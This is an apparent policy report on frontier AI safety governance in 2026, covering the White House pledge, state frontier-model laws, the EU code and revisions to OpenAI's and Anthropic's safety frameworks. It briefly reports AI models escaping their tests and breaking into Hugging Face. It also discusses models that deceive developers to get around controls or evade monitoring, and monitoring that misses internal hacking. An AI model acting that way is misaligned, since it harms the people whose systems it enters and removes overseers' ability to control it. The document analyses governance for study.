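*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes the text in which each signer promised four layers of controls and audits. The original text had no timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates with the White House in early December.

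| Layer | What each company promised in September | What it agreed to in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities, and make sure they do not hack systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Give a team the power to check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
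| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by 31 December |
| Board committee | Have an independent committee of directors oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January |

The internal team and the external auditor both check whether the company's controls work "as intended", but the company decides what the controls are for. An audit of this kind can catch a company ignoring its own rules, but not rules that are too weak. Suppose a company sets its monitoring to flag only attempts by a model to reach the open internet. An auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring worked as intended, even if the model was breaking into other systems on the company's own network.

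The signers also left open who counts as an independent auditor. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to a few of those controls. Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations had proposed a stricter definition in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They would rule out evaluators that AI companies own or govern, that do other significant business with those companies, or whose pay depends on what they find. They also want evaluators to have full control over what they publish. If a company alone judged its auditor's independence, it could meet the December deadline with an auditor that failed all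 of these conditions.

Companies face no penalty for breaking the pledge. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by companies. LaCasse describes the December deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

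Most of the follow-up so far has been setting dates. The White House created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study risks from AI in cybersecurity and biology, and the problem of controlling the models themselves. It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The government is therefore asking for more than the companies offered in September, but has no new legal power to require it.

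Two more pledges followed in late 2026. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Dumfries House Principles came in December, after two months of negotiation. They were drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on relations between Britain and the United States. The signers promised to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Both pledges are too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has broken them.

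### The arguments for and against

The best argument for the Joint Commitment is speed. Zuckerberg and the other executives agreed on a text within about a week of his conversation with Johnson, and the companies should have auditors by the end of the year. Congress has been discussing AI since before the first pledge. Zuckerberg said the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes it as in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures also let companies try different methods before a legislature writes one into law.

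Critics had made the opposite case before the accord existed. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for safety standards set and enforced by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that left states free to go further. They said recent voluntary steps toward transparency were progress but would reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

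The coalition complained that lawmakers and the public cannot tell whether companies follow their own commitments. The Joint Commitment meets part of this complaint, because the companies have now promised independent audits. But under the fourth layer, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, which does not help lawmakers or the public check compliance unless the company also publishes the report.

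Defenders of self-regulation reply that outsiders do not understand the technology well enough to regulate it. Trump said the models were so complex that it was very hard for outsiders to examine them. This argument is hard to reconcile with the accord he had just signed, which depends on outside auditors examining the models. Auditors who can assess a model's controls for the company that hires them can also assess them for a regulator.

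A better reply is that the technology changes faster than the law. Johnson said that an earlier House report on AI policy had been "rendered obsolete" by technical progress. A statute that listed particular tests would probably become obsolete too. But Congress could require companies to meet a general standard and let an agency update the details, as it does in other technical fields. The main disagreement is over who should update them, since a company can do it faster than an agency but can also do it in its own favour.

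Huang denied that innovation and safety conflict. If he is right, companies have little reason to break their promises, and enforcement would burden them little. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagrees. Duball quotes him as blaming unsafe decisions on a race between developers whose harms fall on the public, and he thinks only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself can reduce the risk. The 2023 results fit Pascal's view somewhat better. Companies scored well where disclosure helped them sell a product and badly on security, which costs money and is rarely visible to customers. But this is weak evidence, because companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret.

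### Whether the pledges forestalled a law

The pledges did not stop every government from acting. Biden issued his executive order after the 2023 pledge, the EU completed its AI Act, and California passed SB 53 in 2025 after both early pledges. The veto of SB 1047 fits better with the idea that pledges forestall regulation, but the governor said he objected because the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

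The case for seeing pledges as a way to forestall laws is strongest in Washington in September 2026. Senators were working on a framework for AI when the coalition wrote to them. Two weeks later, the president and the Speaker could point to a voluntary agreement based on a draft by one of the companies that a law would have regulated. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing." The agreement was very well timed if its aim was to give opponents of a law an alternative.

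The pledge could not have caused the deadlock in Congress, which began before it. Trump already opposed federal legislation, and Johnson called consensus on AI "elusive" at the time of the accord. Part of the dispute was over state laws. The White House had proposed a national framework that would override them without creating a new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The coalition wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. Earlier attempts in Congress to override state AI laws had failed. The pledge dealt with auditors and board committees and did nothing to settle this dispute.

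A pledge also can't lower the chance of a law by more than that chance was to begin with. Suppose that in September 2026 a federal safety law had a 10% chance of passing before the end of the year. Even if the pledge removed that chance completely, there was already a 90% chance that no law would pass. The true figure is unknown, but with the president opposed and Congress divided it was probably low. Deadlock therefore explains most of why no law passed in 2026, and the pledges explain at most a small part.

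The pledges might have had a larger effect in 2023 and 2024, when positions were less fixed, by making the problem seem less urgent. There is no good way to test this. A lawmaker dropping a bill and citing a pledge as the reason would be some evidence, but opponents of a bill can also cite a pledge when they would have voted against it anyway.

The accord did not end the demand for a law. In November, Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the task force for security standards for AI agents. By early December, LaCasse reports, Anthropic and OpenAI had published their views on what regulation should look like, and Bill Gates had asked Congress for a standalone AI regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed the accord, yet they were taking part in a debate about the law that it might have forestalled. They may want a law, or they may expect one and want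 to influence its contents.

The November midterm elections changed the prospects for legislation more than any pledge has. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed, including the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House and rival bills in the Senate, lapse when its term ends on 3 January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Any new bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. The last deadlines in the Joint Commitment fall four weeks after the new Congress meets, so its members can see whether the companies kept to the timetable they had agreed to.

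## How companies' own safety rules became legal duties

While Congress was deadlocked, three states passed laws on frontier models. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state can punish a company that breaks its own rules.

### From company document to statute

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which it called a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's. The companies sometimes openly borrowed from one another. OpenAI credits Meta's framework for some of its own criteria in footnotes to the second version of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and notes there that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's.

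Legislators then treated frameworks as accepted practice. In the opening findings of the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature called them an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established, but found that not every developer reported enough to protect the public. Both parts of this finding support a law, since a duty to publish a framework is workable if the leading companies already do so, and companies that publish too little may need to be forced. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the finding almost word for word.

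The California Legislature lists three advocacy groups, and no AI companies, as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI opposed an early version of the bill but now wants the law strengthened. The companies' early frameworks therefore seem to have influenced the law mainly by example. A year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, a duty based on what companies were already doing was probably also easier to pass.

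### What SB 53 requires

California defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded startup with little revenue can therefore train a highly capable model without publishing a safety framework, though it must still publish a basic report on the model and report serious incidents. A developer that trains an equally capable model with less computing than the threshold is not covered.

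The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes harm that happens to users one at a time, even if it affects many users.

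A large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including setting and testing thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, securing unreleased model weights, responding to incidents, and managing the risks of using its models internally. A developer could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by stating that it consults them when it sees fit.

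The developer must review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days. The 30-day rule should help prevent the unannounced changes that Zhu found in voluntary frameworks. But the developer doesn't need anyone's approval to change the framework, even to weaken it.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

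Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Most incidents count only if they have already caused injury, death or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's models did not trigger the law when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

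A company can face a penalty for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a misleading statement, or not following its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties. Each penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need a framework.

### What the legislature copied and what it left out

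OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches the High level in biology, for example, if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI promised not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

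SB 53 copies the frameworks' sequence of thresholds, tests and safeguards, and mentions "multiple-tiered thresholds". But it only requires a developer to describe how it applies safeguards "based on the results of assessments". It does not require the safeguards to be adequate, and it leaves out the frameworks' most demanding promise, which is to hold back a model that lacks adequate safeguards. A developer has to keep that promise only if it writes it into its legal framework.

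### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first chose a stricter approach. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 banned large developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required annual independent audits. Under that ban, a court could have found a release unlawful even if the company had followed its own framework.

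Hochul signed on the condition that lawmakers amend the act. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version of March 2026, which dropped the ban and the audits and took its framework requirements from California. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. California's governor had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

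Illinois went further than California in July 2026 by requiring an annual independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, which gives the public more information than the White House accord does. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that the audits test whether companies comply with "their own standards", so a company with a weak framework can still pass. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

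| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
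| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

This report's description of the Illinois penalties comes from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). As of December 2026, only California among the three states has a framework duty in force.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act directly requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with input from companies and other groups, describes one way to do this. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must write a framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The chapter is much more specific than SB 53 about what the framework must contain, and it names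 four risks that every signer must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. A signer can follow the code to show that it complies, and the Commission has promised signers less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that refuses to sign has to show by some other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

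OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Under the Act, companies had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. By December 2026 the Commission had held this power for only four months, so there is little evidence of how it will use it.

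### Which powers the early companies kept

Under the state laws, developers keep most of the power to write, interpret and revise their frameworks, but they have clearly lost the power to decide what happens after a breach. In Europe, developers that signed the code have also given up much of the power to write their frameworks, because the code specifies so much of the content.

SB 53 is a good outcome for companies that moved early, because it comes fairly close to the cheapest case in the earlier worked example, in which lawmakers copy a company's voluntary programme and ask for nothing more. But the law also lets latecomers write their own frameworks, so companies that had done nothing before 2025 kept as much formal control as Anthropic, which is another case of free-riding. The early companies' advantage over latecomers is smaller than this shared benefit, and comes from already having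 documents and staff in place.

Without the frameworks, California might have passed a similar law or none. The legislature's findings are good evidence that existing practice helped make the case for SB 53, but they do not show what lawmakers would have done without that practice.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 was a disagreement about what a company's safety framework meant. In early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

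The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by leaving out a safeguard its Preparedness Framework required at that level. Nolan (2026) reports the allegation and OpenAI's denial in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

The disputed wording is in a table. One column lists the safeguards required for models that are High in cybersecurity. They include, "for large-scale internal deployment", safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them. The list does not mention autonomy. The neighbouring column, which describes the risks, warns that such a model could get around OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

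OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report. It had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its internal experts, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

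The text gives each side some support. The Midas Project's reading of the list of safeguards is the more natural one, because the list has no autonomy condition. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier reading by an outsider, also took the safeguards to be required, but added "probably". OpenAI's account of the list's purpose is still plausible, because the sentence about autonomy is the only part of the risk description that explains why misalignment safeguards would be needed. The rest is about attackers misusing the model.

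The safeguard applies to large-scale use inside OpenAI, not to public release. Under either reading, a court assessing the allegation would also need to know how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model and what "large-scale" means.

SB 53 does not specify how courts should resolve ambiguities in a company's framework. Its good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failures to follow the framework, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework may not have a complete defence. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but a framework is not a contract, and a judge might not do the same.

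There was no official finding when the early reports appeared. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's models had escaped from their tests, experts again questioned whether the company had put the same safeguard in place, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, still said only that "some have claimed" there was a violation.

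Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, so long as it does not break the plan or lie about it.

### Why a company may promise less

Johnston's point also shows that once a company can be punished for breaking a published promise, it could avoid such disputes and reduce its risk by leaving the promise out of the legal document.

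Suppose a developer is deciding whether its legal framework should promise dangerous-capability tests every three months. It estimates a 10% chance that it will miss a date this year and, if it does, a 20% chance that the Attorney General will obtain the full $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is $20,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. But if the developer can publish the same promise in a separate voluntary document, it avoids that penalty and still gets most of the credit. Even a low penalty therefore gives it a reason to keep the promise out of its legal framework, and lawyers' fees and the publicity of an investigation strengthen that reason.

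A developer could still violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk if it claimed to follow its voluntary policy while secretly ignoring it. Consumer and securities law might also apply. But a company that openly dropped a voluntary promise would face much less legal risk under SB 53 than one that broke a promise in the framework the law requires.

Promising less can also be more honest. Williams and Freund argue that it is better to be candid about constraints than to leave in place commitments nobody will follow. A company that expects to miss its quarterly tests should not promise them in either document.

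### Anthropic's two documents

In December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary statement of what it believed good practice should be, because good practice might go beyond the law or differ from it.

Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it drops the earlier pause commitment. It also adds a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. SB 53 requires Anthropic to justify material changes to the legal framework, not the voluntary policy, but the company published its reasons for this change anyway.

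According to Williams and Freund, one reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because doing so might require it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Legal penalties would strengthen this incentive, but it exists without them. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute raises the same concern, because under OpenAI's reading, whether an expensive safeguard was required depended on the company's own finding about autonomy.

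The voluntary policy became stricter in other ways. Anthropic now promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. The reports are to explain why it decided to go ahead with its models and cover some that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund consider this a real improvement, though they point out that the company still mostly evaluates its own work.

Anthropic's new voluntary policy drops radiological and nuclear risks from its categories and no longer mentions cyber operations. SB 53 includes all of these in its definition of catastrophic risk, so the company's legal framework must still address them.

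### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, less than four months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The document serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework the European code requires.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
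| Models at the highest capability level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No promise to halt development; do not deploy if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |
| Misalignment safeguards for a model that is High in cybersecurity | Listed, for large-scale internal deployment | No equivalent requirement |
| Manipulation of the public | Not among the listed risks | Included, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |

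Much of the wording is the same. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its highest cybersecurity level in almost exactly the words that define Critical in the older document. But only the older document includes a promise to halt development at that level.

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one and says it casts serious doubt on the promises OpenAI left out. The group also points out that the Preparedness Framework provides for third parties to evaluate models and test safeguards, while under the new document OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from experts.

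OpenAI (2026) gives a different explanation. It says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its safety work and includes practices beyond what the law requires, while the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. Separating the two is practical because California and the EU use their own definitions and thresholds, and a company may want to try new safety methods without making each one a legal duty.

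The critics are right that the legal document contains weaker promises, but it also covers more risks. It applies to much smaller disasters and adds manipulation, which the EU code requires companies to address. It also commits OpenAI to publish its reasons for material changes within 30 days. The document is broader on topics that lawmakers or the code specified, and thinner where they left the content to the company. This pattern would be expected if the threat of penalties discouraged voluntary promises. But it does not prove that OpenAI was trying to avoid liability, because the company also needed a document that fitted both sets of rules.

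In August 2026, OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused some training and testing, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The group Not For Private Gain notes, however, that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August without adding standards for Critical models to the framework, and accuses the company of improvising its safeguards.

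OpenAI could answer that it had by then announced specific measures for Astra, including isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights. Whether these measures satisfied the promise to halt development is debatable. But California would find it hard to penalize OpenAI for breaking that promise, because it is not in the legal framework.

The Attorney General has another way to question such decisions, though it applies only to OpenAI. When the company restructured in 2025, California and Delaware obtained 20 binding concessions from it, including a requirement that directors consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can also stop a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay.

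New York may be able to limit every large developer's incentive to promise less. Its law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them only to describe how they approach it. New York's law also gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules and consider further reporting requirements. If the office uses that power to demand specifics, companies will have less room from January 2027 to leave their most demanding promises out of the legal document.

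## What happened to early promises to pause when competitors did not follow

OpenAI's legal framework left out the promise that burdens an AI developer most, which is to stop developing a model until it has adequate safeguards. Testing a model or publishing a report takes some time and money, but stopping also lets competitors that continue catch up or pull ahead. Anthropic made a promise of this kind in September 2023, when no law required it, and withdrew it in February 2026.

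### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

The changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the pause promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards."

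The policy seems to have worked while the safeguards were feasible. Anthropic says it developed better classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous content, to meet the ASL-3 standard. It kept its promise to have adequate safeguards when it first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, but that same month it narrowed what those safeguards had to cover. It changed a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The previous text had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor.

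| Version | In force from | Promise to pause | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Made | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept | Adds a threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Kept | Splits that threshold in two and adds one for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Kept | Narrows the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped | Adds a safety roadmap, risk reports and promises that depend on competitors |
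| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Not restored | States that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Not restored | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Not restored | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Not restored | Still the current version in December 2026 |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors.

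Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* moved the most demanding safeguards into its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The current text, version 3.4 (2026), adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic could still decide against a pause without breaking this commitment.

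### Goals and reports in place of a promise

Anthropic grades its own progress toward the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such workarounds. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the goal in October 2026, after building an automated system and comparing it with several months of bounty results.

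That goal was demanding and had a deadline, although Anthropic judged its own success. Other goals, such as launching some security research projects, were much easier. Anthropic has to report any goal it misses, but it doesn't have to stop training.

The chief executive and one other officer approve each risk report and decide whether to go ahead with the models it covers. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors create similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve, and the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors. The company must get an outside review if it has a "highly capable" model and has removed so much from the public report that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists five changes to the policy since the previous report.

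A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI's own contribution to research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold.

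Under the 2025 versions, Anthropic could not have kept training or deploying a model that crossed a similar threshold unless the required safeguards were in place. Under version 3.4, it must carry out security projects, monitor its internal AI development, test its models' alignment and publish the results, but none of these duties requires it to pause training or deployment.

### The pause game

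A simple game shows why a company might withdraw a promise to pause. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pause until their safeguards are ready. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for the company.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. Whatever B does, A is better off continuing, and the same is true for B. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both continue and get 1, although both would get 3 if they paused together.

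Suppose A promises to pause whatever B does. If B believes A, it will continue, because 4 is better than 3. A is left with 0 and could get 1 by breaking its promise, so B has good reason to doubt the promise. A could make the promise more believable by accepting a penalty of more than 1 for breaking it. But B would still continue, and A would be left with 0, which is worse than if it had promised nothing.

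A conditional commitment works better. If A promises to pause only if B does, B can no longer get 4, because A will continue if B continues. B gets 1 if it continues and 3 if it pauses, so it pauses. A still needs a penalty of more than 1 to stop it from breaking its promise once B has paused, but it no longer risks getting 0.

If two companies each promise to pause once the other does, both might continue without breaking their word, each waiting for the other to stop. They need to agree on a date, or one of them has to stop first.

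They also need a way to check, because a company could announce a pause and secretly keep training in its own data centres. Suppose A has a probability *q* of catching B in time to resume its own work. If B cheats, it gets 1 if A catches it and 4 if not, for an average of 4 − 3*q*. This is less than the 3 that B would get from an honest pause only if *q* is more than one third. If a secret lead were worth 10 instead of 4, A would need to catch B about 78% of the time. Verification therefore has to be much better when companies think the next model could put them far ahead.

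In reality, more than two companies make these decisions, and they make them repeatedly. The game also assumes that a company most wants to continue while its competitor pauses. If leaders at both companies feared that an unsafe model would ruin them, continuing alone might be worth 2 instead of 4. Each company would then prefer to pause if it expected the other to pause, and neither would need a penalty.

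### Conditional commitments in the companies' policies

Anthropic put its conditional commitments in an appendix to version 3.0. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can end the delay if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can already make such an argument, and to wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

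The appendix makes a weaker promise for cases where one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These promises mostly apply when competitors are far behind or already being careful, so a pause would do the company little harm. They don't require a delay in the hardest case, when a careless competitor is close. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions are met, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. Clear evidence about competitors' unreleased work is hard to get, so Anthropic may rarely have to act on its promise to delay while it is in the lead.

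OpenAI had already added a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

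This commitment is also conditional, but it sets out when OpenAI may do less. The conditions are sensible, and the public announcement would at least let others object. But if every developer had the same clause, one careless release could allow all the others to lower their safeguards to just above the worst developer's level.

### Whether Anthropic was right to withdraw its promise

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The company repeated the argument in June 2026 when it called for a coordinated pause. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports its view that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

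Anthropic gave practical reasons too. It had found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they didn't show that it was high either. Longer laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Some of the later safeguards may have been impossible for one company to provide. The company cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible."

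The argument about careless developers is strongest for a long pause. If customers and researchers moved to less careful companies, the total risk might barely fall, or even rise. But a company that pauses stops adding to the risk itself, and if it is in the lead, it slows progress at the frontier until another company catches up. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen." Any developer that considers itself more careful than its competitors can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none of them will pause.

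The main charge against Anthropic is that it broke a promise others had relied on. Anthropic had hoped that other companies would copy its policy and that lawmakers would draw on it, and both did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He doesn't say how many had the pause promise in mind, but anyone who joined because Anthropic had promised to stop if necessary has reason to feel misled.

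When Anthropic wrote the first version, it already recognized that it might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone, and it hoped governments would help by the time it needed them. It could have said then that the promise depended on that help.

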